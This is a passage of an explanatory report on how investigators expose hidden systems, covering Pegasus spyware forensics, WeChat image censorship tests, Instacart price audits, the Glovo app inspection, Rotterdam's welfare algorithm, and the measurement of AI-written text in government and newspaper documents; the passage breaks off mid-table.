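Before publication, Forbidden Stories and Amnesty asked Citizen Lab to check the work. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirms infections in four iPhone backups and judges the method sound. The lab had received the backups and a description of the method, but no information about the devices or the investigation. The Wire, an Indian news site that took part in the project, calls this a blind test because Citizen Lab did its analysis without knowing Amnesty's results. The Wire mentions only three backups, but Citizen Lab's own figure of four is more reliable.

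The review was blind in the sense that Citizen Lab did not know what Amnesty had found on each phone. But according to The Wire, Amnesty had chosen backups in which it had already found traces, and neither account mentions any from phones thought to be uninfected. A reviewer who assumed every backup was positive would have been right every time. The review shows that two laboratories could reach the same conclusion from the same records, but it could not measure the false positive rate, which requires a mixture of infected and uninfected phones.

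Citizen Lab also compared the 45 process names in Amnesty's draft with its own list, which it had compiled in much the same way. 28 of them were on its list, and it had not seen any of the 45 in connection with a legitimate app. The 17 names missing from Citizen Lab's list did not have the same support, but they are not necessarily mistakes, since each lab had examined different victims.

### Could both labs be wrong together?

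The agreement would be weaker evidence if both lists came from the same source. In July 2020, a year before the review, Amnesty and Citizen Lab had exchanged the Pegasus domains they knew of. Both then looked for process names that appeared around the time a phone contacted one of those domains. If a domain did not belong to NSO, both labs might have listed the same harmless process.

The reasoning within each list may also be circular, so an early mistake could spread to later entries. Amnesty confirmed that free247downloads.com was NSO's from the Pegasus traces that appeared on Monjib's phone just after the phone opened the domain, and then used that domain to find others. It also accepted some process names because they appeared next to names already on the list.

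Citizen Lab answers the first point by saying that the two groups had independently developed similar ways of finding the domains, as they discovered when they compared their lists. Evidence from outside the lists is more persuasive. The name "bh" was in the 2016 copy of Pegasus, and the times on the leaked list came from neither lab. In September 2021 Apple used traces that Citizen Lab had found to fix the iMessage flaw behind that year's attacks. Google's security researchers later analyzed a copy of the attack, which confirmed that the labs had been right to infer a working zero-click attack from the logs. The analysis did not prove who had sold the attack, but NSO's internal documents, the subject of Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), have since provided evidence about the seller.

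The objection that the evidence is circular is therefore weak when a case has a long timeline that includes "bh" or a Pegasus server. It is stronger when the only evidence is one process name that the labs know because it appeared alongside other suspect names.

### The Indian inquiry

India's Supreme Court ordered a "thorough inquiry" on 27 October 2021 after journalists said they had been targets, as CPJ's *Lawyer Apar Gupta* (2021) reports. The court appointed a technical committee under a retired judge, R.V. Raveendran. The committee heard 13 experts and petitioners between December 2021 and February 2022, according to Supreme Court Observer's *The Pegasus Probe*. It also sent Amnesty questions about the forensic method, and Amnesty International (2022) answered by letter eight days later.

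The Leaflet's *Justice R.V. Raveendran committee found no conclusive proof of use of Pegasus* reported that the committee found malicious software on five of the 29 phones it examined, but could not say that the software was Pegasus. The Wire (2022) also reported that there was no conclusive proof of whether it was Pegasus, whereas Roy's *No Pegasus spyware found in 29 mobile phones examined by Supreme Court* reported that it was not. The Chief Justice said in court in August 2022 that the government had not cooperated.

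These are different findings, and only the second would contradict Amnesty, which had reported successful infections of two Indian journalists' iPhones in 2021. Even then, a reader would need to know whether the committee had the same phones, whether their owners had reset them, and which indicators it used. None of this can be determined from the totals, and the committee submitted its report to the court in a sealed cover. Some records from early 2021 would also have expired by the time the committee was working. Its result is best treated as inconclusive. The government was the party most likely to know whether Pegasus had been used, and it refused to help the committee, though this doesn't prove that it used Pegasus.

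### The Catalan disputes

In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus customers had targeted Catalan politicians. Jonathan Scott, a critic of both labs, responded with seven reports in 2022 and 2023, attacking the Catalan findings and earlier cases from Morocco and Rwanda. He wrote one of the reports with Gregorio Martin. Syynimaa reviewed all seven in *Attacking NGO Research with Pseudoscience* and judged them a disinformation campaign built on logical fallacies.

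Scott called MVT "nothing more than a search for keywords" and tried to show that anyone could trigger a false detection. In one experiment, nine people sent themselves WhatsApp messages containing Pegasus domains. MVT flagged eight people's backups, and the ninth person could not make one. Scott reported this as a false positive rate of 88.9%. In other experiments, MVT also flagged Pegasus process names added to a backup, Pegasus addresses opened on an iPhone with no internet connection, and an app installed under a name from the indicator list.

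Syynimaa accepts that MVT searches for known names and replies that its warnings are only a starting point for an analyst. This answers most of Scott's case well. The 88.9% measures how often MVT finds a planted indicator, not how often one turns up by accident on an uninfected phone. But something like the WhatsApp experiment could happen innocently. A journalist might forward a suspicious link to warn colleagues, and the colleagues' phones would then contain a Pegasus domain although nobody had attacked them.

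MVT also had a genuine false positive. Amnesty had listed the settings file that stops crash reports as an indicator of spyware, but withdrew that indicator in January 2022. Scott argued that this invalidated every case in which the file had appeared. Syynimaa points out that the file was one trace among many in most of Amnesty's cases. Those cases hardly depend on it, but any finding based on the file alone would have to be withdrawn. Syynimaa goes too far in claiming that false positives are "not an issue" because analysts check each one. That is true only if the analysts catch them, and the published evidence does not show how often they do.

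Another dispute concerned Amnesty's use of its own method to confirm infections in three Catalan cases. Scott objected that Amnesty could not have verified one of the Pegasus domains because it had expired six months earlier. Amnesty had checked the phones, not the server, so this objection does not apply. Three cases are still a small sample, however, and the two labs had shared information before. Scott also complained that the labs had not explained how they derived their indicators. This is true of Citizen Lab's secret server fingerprints, though the lack of explanation does not make them wrong.

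Scott's objection about the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence, is stronger. The labs often had only a backup that someone else had made, and a backup can be edited. Syynimaa replies that the possibility of tampering does not show that anyone tampered. A better reply for the Pegasus Project is that the tests were done before July 2021, when Amnesty published most of the process names. A forger would have had to guess the names and place them at plausible times in several databases. Forgery became easier once the list was public, so for later cases it matters more who made the backup and when, and whether the phone also contains traces that the labs have kept secret.

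### Why a clean result proves little

Most of these arguments are about whether a positive result is reliable, but a negative result is much weaker evidence. The traces may be gone because the owner replaced or reset the phone, or because the browser deleted its history, which Safari does after a few months. They may also never have existed, since the database of processes has entries only for times when the phone was using mobile data, and spyware that sent everything over Wi-Fi might not appear in it. Later versions of Pegasus also deleted their entries more completely.

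A backup contains only part of what is on the phone. For example, it leaves out Safari's store of website icons, which analysts can read only on a jailbroken phone. That store supplied a line in Radi's timeline. In iOS 14.8, released a few weeks after the Pegasus Project, Apple also removed the log of account lookups from backups. Maynier could not determine why. Analysts had found traces in that log for 27 of the 41 phones whose details Amnesty published, more than in any other source.

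A test also cannot find spyware whose traces nobody has identified yet. Even with access to unpublished indicators and results from more than 1,000 devices, O’Cearbhaill and Marczak thought that NSO might have versions of Pegasus they could not detect. After the Pegasus Project, Amnesty discovered that backups contain another record of running processes, which it had not examined in 2021. A backup that showed no traces of spyware then might show them now, so people who fear an attack have good reason to keep old backups.

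## Exposing hidden algorithms through apps, tests and records, 2016 to 2025

Investigators can learn little from a phone backup about a system that runs on the operator's own servers. A shopper who pays more for eggs, or a courier who gets fewer shifts, sees only the outcome, which could come from machine learning (software that derives its rules from past data), a fixed formula or an employee's decision.

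Investigators of such systems often start with the outcomes. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial program, had given criminal defendants with whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica did not have the program's formula, so it could not show how this disparity arose. Later investigators tried to learn more about how such systems worked.

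### Altered pictures on WeChat

WeChat, the dominant chat app in China, hides some pictures without telling anyone. The person who posted the picture and users with foreign accounts still see it, but it disappears for users who signed up with a mainland Chinese phone number. Citizen Lab noticed this in January 2017 while pasting news articles about a crackdown on human rights lawyers into group chats. It then found 58 blocked pictures about the crackdown on Moments, WeChat's feed of friends' posts. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had not responded when the South China Morning Post published *China’s WeChat censoring your sensitive photos, not just text, study shows*.

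WeChat treated foreign and mainland accounts differently, which allowed researchers to test its filtering for Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018). They posted a picture from a foreign account, waited 60 seconds and checked whether a mainland account could see it. Automatic removal usually took between 5 and 30 seconds. Each test showed only whether a picture was blocked, so they altered blocked pictures in various ways and recorded which versions got through. This is black-box testing, in which the tester controls what goes into a system and sees what comes out, but cannot look inside.

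One of WeChat's two filters reads text in pictures. Programs that do this usually convert the picture to grey first, often by setting the brightness of each point to 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The researchers wrote banned phrases in a bright colour on a grey background whose brightness matched the value this formula gives the letters. A person can read the text, but the letters vanish when a program converts the picture with that formula. The researchers first tried this on an open-source text reader whose code they could inspect, and found that it worked reliably only with the right formula. On WeChat, two other formulas failed for most colours, but with the formula above, all 150 pictures in a larger test got through. This is also evidence that the filter was not a human censor, who could have read the text.

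Citizen Lab concluded that the other filter, which blocks pictures that contain no text, compares each upload with a blacklist of particular pictures, rather than using a machine-learning classifier to recognise subjects such as the face of the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Tencent advertised a classifier of this kind to other companies, so the researchers posted its sample pictures of knives, guns and crowds, and WeChat blocked none of them. They then mirrored 15 pictures that WeChat did block. Mirroring doesn't change what a picture shows, and Tencent's classifier still recognised its own samples after mirroring, but WeChat let all 15 through. Further alterations narrowed down how the filter compares pictures.

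| Alteration to blocked pictures | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | All 15 got through | Recognising the subject |
| Turning by 90 degrees | All 15 got through | A comparison that ignores orientation |
| Squashing to 70% of the height | All 15 got through | Stretching every upload to one fixed shape |
| Inverting the colours | 4 of 15 got through | Comparing brightness point by point |
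| Blurring | All got through once blurred enough | A comparison that ignores edges |

The researchers never identified the method. They found an Intel document and a Tencent patent that described ways of comparing pictures, but neither fully matched WeChat's behaviour. They also could not completely rule out machine learning, because a neural network might be making the comparison. WeChat's compression of large pictures sometimes misled them, because the loss of quality was occasionally enough to get a picture past the filter. They discovered this by downloading their own posts and testing the compressed copies.

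A year later, Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) found a simpler mechanism in private and group chats. WeChat keeps an index of MD5 hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, and immediately blocks any picture whose code is in the index. This lookup needs no AI. But according to the University of Toronto's *Citizen Lab research outlines how WeChat uses high-tech algorithms to censor images*, WeChat also analyses pictures that pass this check and compares them with ones it has already censored, so users unknowingly help to extend the blacklist. The lookup and the slower analysis have the same effect for the recipient.

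The 2018 study also described how users could get text past the filter, either by using the grey background or by building each character out of many small squares or letters. Publishing these methods showed Tencent what to fix, much as Amnesty's published indicators had shown NSO which traces to remove.

### Many shoppers, one basket

Citizen Lab could run its tests from a few of its own accounts, but testing whether a shop charges people different prices requires many real customers, because the price might depend on who they are. In a crowd-sourced audit, volunteers make the same request at the same time and pool their results.

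Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) used this method on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the newsroom More Perfect Union. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their baskets, mostly while on a video call with the researchers, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable results. Many of the other baskets had missing items or the wrong size of a product, or were from the wrong store.

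Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

The design addresses several innocent explanations for the price differences. The volunteers shopped simultaneously, so prices had little time to change. In one test, 14 of the people with usable results sat in the same conference room, and their prices varied in the same way as everyone else's, so location was not the cause. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and prices within each group matched on every item. This suggests that Instacart was sorting customers into groups rather than calculating a price for each person.

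Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain the differences. This is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data, but does not prove it. The 193 volunteers, spread over five stores, were too few to reveal a small effect, and the researchers collected no shopping history in the Safeway tests. However, Instacart said that brands using its advertising product may base discounts on customers' behaviour.

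Consumer Reports (2025) petitioned the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Instacart's "use of artificial intelligence." The screenshots alone could not show that Instacart used AI, because a program can randomly assign shoppers to price groups without it. The evidence for AI came from the company's marketing. Instacart had bought Eversight, a pricing software firm, in 2022 and advertised the firm's product on a web page with the slogan "Optimize your pricing with AI." On the same page, Instacart told retailers that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

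The screenshots also gave a misleading impression of who was responsible. Target told Groundwork Collaborative that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. For other chains, Instacart said that ten retail partners ran such tests through its platform.

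The study's best-known figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four, is weaker than its other findings. The study applies the 7% variation to a year's groceries, which seems to compare a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, few households would consistently get the highest prices.

The groups published the study in December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart said it was ending the price tests, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

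### Taking apart a courier's app

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, manages its couriers through a phone app. Investigators can learn more from an app than from a price on a screen. They can reverse engineer it, taking the software apart to work out what it does, and look for the names of data fields and of other companies' tracking code. They can also route the phone's connection through a computer they control and read what the app sends and receives.

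Reversing.works, a group that analyses digital platforms and was called Tracking Exposed until 2023, investigated the Glovo app. According to the group's *Reverse engineering per le masse*, the work started with a courier whose account had disappeared from the app. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that Reversing.works researchers Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori found the app sending personal data, including phone numbers, email addresses and locations, to Braze and mParticle, two companies that Glovo's privacy policy did not mention. It did so even when the test user was not working a shift. The app also handled a score that matched neither of the ratings Glovo had made public, which the researchers called a "hidden rating." Glovo declined to comment on the score.

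Agosti and Priori gave their findings to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which was already investigating Foodinho. On 7 July 2023 the authority received a report about the courier app, very probably theirs, and later that month it inspected the company again. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the results. The inspectors could look at Glovo's servers and databases and check what the researchers had inferred from the app.

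The inspectors confirmed that Braze received couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers, and that mParticle received the identification numbers. Foodinho conceded that these companies' code inside the app could also send them other data.

Foodinho said it tracked couriers only during their shifts. It then admitted that the Google Maps component in its app also collected their positions at other times and that its systems received them, though it said it did not use the data. A bug in 2021 might also have caused continuous tracking.

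The inspectors found a field named "rating" in the data passing between the app and Glovo's servers, separate from the "excellence score" that couriers could see. Foodinho at first said it did not know what the field meant. It later said the field was left over from an old version of the app, and that since 2021 the system had given every courier the same value, 4.5. The inspectors queried the server and got 4.5. They also found a database table of ratings calculated from customer feedback. Foodinho said these ratings were for a business model it did not use in Italy, although the system still calculated them for Italian couriers.

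The researchers were therefore right that an undisclosed rating existed, but they could not tell from the app whether it affected anyone's work. In July 2023 the value in the app probably had no effect. The disclosed excellence score mattered more because it influenced which couriers could book shifts first. This score was a weighted sum. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer feedback for 33%, work at busy times for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. The system compared each courier with the rest of the city's fleet and gave recent days more weight. As Foodinho described it, the score needs no machine learning, though an outsider might well have called it AI.

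The case that started the investigation shows how hard it can be to tell a person's decision from a machine's. Sebastian Galassi, a courier, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. Two days later, his account received a message saying Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken the terms and conditions. An employee had closed the account by hand after learning of his death, to stop anyone else from using it, and the system had then automatically sent its standard message. Foodinho blamed human error, but the Garante Privacy rejected this explanation because the company had set up the system to send that message whenever an account's status changed.

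The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and announced the decision on 22 November 2024. MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024) lists tracking outside working hours, use of biometric data and automated decision-making among the violations, which affected more than 35,000 couriers. The authority also ordered the company to stop using facial recognition to verify couriers' identities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay a reduced fine.

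Reversing.works's analysis of the app was only partly responsible for the fine and seems to have contributed mainly the evidence on location and data sharing. The authority had opened the case nine months before it received the report about the app, and it found the problems with biometric data and account closures through its own inspections. The analysis may also have an effect outside Italy, since EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* describes a plan to use the decision, without repeating the investigation, in other countries where Glovo operates.

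### Running Rotterdam's model

The Garante had legal powers to inspect Foodinho's systems, whereas journalists have to ask for information. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the newsroom and its partners filed more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries for details of systems used to detect welfare fraud. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

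From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year, and some of them had to let investigators search their homes. It also chose people at random and by theme, such as all young men in a neighbourhood, so a person called in for an interview could not infer that a model had picked them.

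Rotterdam released the source code, a list of the model's inputs and the city's own evaluations. It handed over the finished model only when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data, which consisted of records of past investigations, and instead sent charts summarising them. But the file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and later asked the journalists to delete the data. Lighthouse Reports had decided to keep the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

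These materials established how the model worked. It was a gradient boosting machine, a form of machine learning, and it combined 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and produced a number, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. It used 315 inputs, from age and language to caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, so caseworkers' judgement also affected the score.

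With the model on their own computers, the journalists could do what Citizen Lab had done with pictures, but they saw the exact score each time. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the records, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and ran both through the model. Everything else about each person stayed the same. They counted a score as high-risk if it was above the level that the top 10% of the original records reached, and checked whether

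P(high risk | woman, other traits) = P(high risk | man, other traits).

Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to exceed the threshold. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch, which matters because language can stand in for ethnic origin. The method also showed that most of the parents' higher risk came from other traits that parents tended to have. In the original records, parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the rate was only 1.09 times the expected one.

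The test contradicted Accenture's promise of "unbiased citizen outcomes" and a Rotterdam alderman's statement that there was "no bias in both the input and output," both reported by the Pulitzer Center. The city had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

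It is harder to judge how well the model found fraud. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than random selection, but the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed its performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing." Random checks had found violations, including honest mistakes, among about 21% of recipients. If the city's figure refers to the share of correct flags, the model would have been right about roughly three in ten of the people it flagged and wrong about the rest. It also treated young people as especially risky with little basis. Its training data included 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

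Lighthouse Reports did not get the labels recording who had broken the rules, so it could prove that the model scored women higher than otherwise identical men, but could not tell whether it wrongly flagged women more often than men. Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as pensioners with small children, though tests on artificial data mostly gave similar results. The city had retrained the model every year, so the findings apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

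Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the investigation did not stop it. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the pause came after government-backed auditors warned that some of the model's data could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city accepted the journalists' findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It was working on a replacement but declined to share details.

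## Measuring AI-written text in public documents, 2023 to 2026

The journalists in Rotterdam had a copy of the city's model and could run it as often as they liked, but when an official drafts a document with a chatbot, outsiders usually get only the document. Investigators have used three kinds of evidence from such texts: traces of the chatbot that nobody removed, shifts in vocabulary across thousands of documents, and results from AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. None of these requires the AI company's help, whereas a watermark works only if the company has built one in.

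### Leftovers and invented references

A leftover may be a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model", a fragment of code, or a reference to a work that does not exist. Language models produce references by predicting likely words, so they can attribute a nonexistent paper to a real researcher and a real journal, and give it a correctly formatted identifier.

In May 2025 the Trump administration published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood disease, which cited more than 500 sources. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of them could not be found. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as the first author of a study of adolescent anxiety, told the news site that she and her colleagues had not written it.

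Anyone can repeat the check. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) describes three checks of the Keyes reference. A search for the title found no such article, the identifier led to an error page, and the journal issue contained a different article by different authors. A typing mistake would normally cause only one of these checks to fail. Tuquero counts four nonexistent papers, and NOTUS describes only four in detail, but the administration later removed all seven references, which supports the higher count of seven.

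Invented references in the White House's MAHA report made AI use likely, and some of its links contained more direct evidence, the text "oaicite", which ChatGPT users had seen in the chatbot's output. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post analysis, calls the tag a definitive sign of AI use and found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. The White House blamed "formatting issues". *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) says that officials began replacing the references within hours, noting each change at first, but later stopped noting changes and removed the tags. An investigator who had not saved the first version would then have lost the tags, which were the best evidence of AI use.

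The tags are strong evidence that ChatGPT was used, since it is hard to see how else they could get into a link. They show much less about how it was used. Someone may have asked it for sources and written the text unaided, or may have had it write whole chapters. Who used it is also unknown, because the government declined to name the report's authors.

The second case, from Australia, is better documented. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Letters and emails that the department released under freedom of information law (DEWR, 2025) show what happened after Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references that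 an academic had found. Two were books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal judge.

Deloitte's revised version, dated 26 September, disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The academic, Christopher Rudge, had until then treated AI use as a "strong hypothesis". RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a press story, quotes him calling the disclosure a "confession".

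Rudge was right about the cause of the errors, but the disclosure was about a tool that the department had approved, and hosted itself, for analysing computer code. Deloitte made the relevant admission in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September. According to DEWR's reply, Deloitte wrote that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department objected that Deloitte had never told it this and asked for the final payment of A$97,587.11 back, which Deloitte repaid. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed its review processes but did not mention AI.

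The invented books justified the questions, and the correspondence showed who had used AI and for what. Leftovers are useful for starting inquiries like this, but they don't help measure how common AI drafting is, because they reveal only careless users, and anyone who knows about them can delete them in seconds.

### Shifts in vocabulary

Language models favour some words more than people do. If such a word becomes more common in an archive, the size of the increase indicates how much of the text is AI-written. Suppose a word appears in a share *h* of human sentences and a share *m* of AI sentences. If a share *a* of the archive's sentences comes from AI, the word should appear in a share

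x = (1 − a) × h + a × m

of all its sentences. Rearranging gives a = (x − h) / (m − h). To take invented numbers, if people use a word in 1 sentence per 1,000, models use it in 11, and the archive now has it in 2, then AI wrote about 10% of the sentences.

A single word is a poor guide because a new topic or fashion can make it more common. Researchers combine many words and find the value of *a* that makes the observed frequencies most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Atkinson and O'Bryan trace this use of the method to Weixin Liang and colleagues, who estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT appeared. The method produces an estimate for the whole archive but does not identify which reviews were AI-written.

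Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, applied word counts to individual documents. They took 1,400 written statements to the British parliament and 1,400 motions from the Swedish one, nearly all from before 2021, had a language model summarise each, and then had models write new texts from the summaries. Every word and two-word phrase received a weight, positive if it was more typical of the AI versions and negative if it was more typical of the human ones. The starting weight was

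w = (AI count − human count) / (AI count + human count),

and training then adjusted the weights to reduce errors. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each weight by the number of times the word or phrase occurs, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the sum is zero or more. A reader can inspect every weight, which the researchers consider essential when a label might damage someone's reputation.

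They ran the program on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts from 2021 onwards.

| Share of texts flagged | UK, 2021 | UK, 2026 (to April) | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text flagged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

All or nearly all of the flags in the first period of each series must be mistakes, because ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022. The program made one mistake in each country when it classified whole texts. It makes more mistakes when it classifies individual paragraphs, partly because a statement with a dozen paragraphs offers a dozen chances to err. The British figure for paragraphs also rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, when ministers could hardly have been using ChatGPT. Chance could explain that increase of perhaps ten texts, as could a change in ministers'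 style, but neither would explain a rise to 15.5%.

Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "chatbot" and "Claude" and read the ones that contained any. None disclosed the use of AI. The guidelines that recommend disclosure are not binding, so this broke no rule.

### Trained detectors

Commercial detectors use neural networks or other statistical measures instead of a readable list of words. Pangram, which researchers now use most for public documents, is a neural network trained on human and AI texts. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's makers keep retraining it on difficult human texts to reduce false positives. GPTZero, a rival, measures how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that varies through the text.

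Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, labeling somewhat more than half of those "AI-generated" and the rest "mixed". The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. They found no disclosure of AI use in 193 of the articles and no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers.

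A flag can also lead investigators to suspect the wrong person. In one article that Pangram classed as human-written, the only AI-written part seemed to be a quotation that a source had probably supplied to the reporter.

To find out how often Pangram mistakes human writing for AI, the researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022. It flagged five as AI-written. Evaluators usually measure a detector's false positive rate on old text because they don't have to establish who wrote it. Other evaluations have also used old text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages of blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and The Decoder, a news site, reports the results for all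 three. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) describes a check on 200 human-written texts from RAID, a standard collection for testing detectors.

The largest and newest test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), compared Pangram with general-purpose chatbot models on about 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of the 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

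| Human texts tested | Detector | Wrongly flagged | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,687 English texts from public datasets | Pangram | 0 | 0.04% |
| 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT | Pangram | 5 | 0.23% |
| 495 blog, fiction and scientific passages | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 0.8% |
| 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 1.2% |
| 200 texts from RAID | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 1.9% |
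| 495 blog, fiction and scientific passages | Originality.ai | 19 | 5.9% |

The last column matters most where the count is zero. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts might still be wrong about one in 60. Only the two largest tests can support a claim that the error rate is about one in a thousand or lower, and Pangram employees co-wrote both studies, but the smaller tests agree with them.

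The choice of detector also matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first of seven detectors and notes that Originality.ai catches more AI text than some rivals but also flags more human text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) recommend deciding how many false accusations are tolerable, then comparing detectors on how much AI text they miss.

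According to the Desai study, civil society groups no longer have to get a detector from a specialist company. The researchers gave chatbot models one text and a simple prompt. This cost about $27 per 1,000 documents with one of OpenAI's models, compared with $376 for Pangram. The models' output also includes an explanation of each verdict and quotations of the passages it is based on. A journalist can check whether the quoted features are in the text, although a convincing explanation does not prove that the verdict is right.

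### From flags to a true share

An example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| | 5% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written documents | 500 | 100 |
| of which flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Human-written documents | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| of which flagged | 95 | 99 |
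| All flags | 570 | 194 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 49% |

The investigator doesn't know the true share in advance, but can work it out from the flags. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *a* the true share, the share of documents flagged is d × a + f × (1 − a). Solving for *a* gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

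This is the vocabulary formula with flags in place of a word. With 570 flags it gives (0.057 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.05, and with 194 flags it gives 0.01. The investigator therefore recovers the right proportions, even in the archive where half the flags are wrong.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of both rates. If the false positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the estimate from 570 flags would fall from 5% to 4%. The estimate from 194 flags would turn negative, so false positives alone could account for all of them. Measuring the false positive rate precisely therefore matters much more when the estimate is low.

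With a false positive rate of 0.1% from the old opinion pieces and a detection rate of 97% from the later tests, the formula puts the AI-written or mixed share of newspaper articles at 9.3%, compared with the 9.1% that Pangram flagged. If Pangram caught only 80% of such articles, the estimate would be 11.3%. The main finding holds at either detection rate, provided that local news is no more prone to false flags than national opinion writing, because only about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. In the news pages of the three national papers, however, Pangram flagged only 0.7% of articles, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about one flag in seven wrong.

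### Ten government sources

Atkinson and O'Bryan used Pangram to analyze 3,068 government documents from four American and six Chinese sources. They took at most 100 documents per source for each of the years 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, up to 25 April 2026. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and returns the fraction of the document it classified as AI-written. The researchers averaged these fractions for each source and year.

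In 2021 the average was 0.01 for China's internet regulator and rounded to zero for the other nine sources. It began to rise in 2024. These are the results for 2026:

| Source | Documents | Mean AI fraction | 95% interval |
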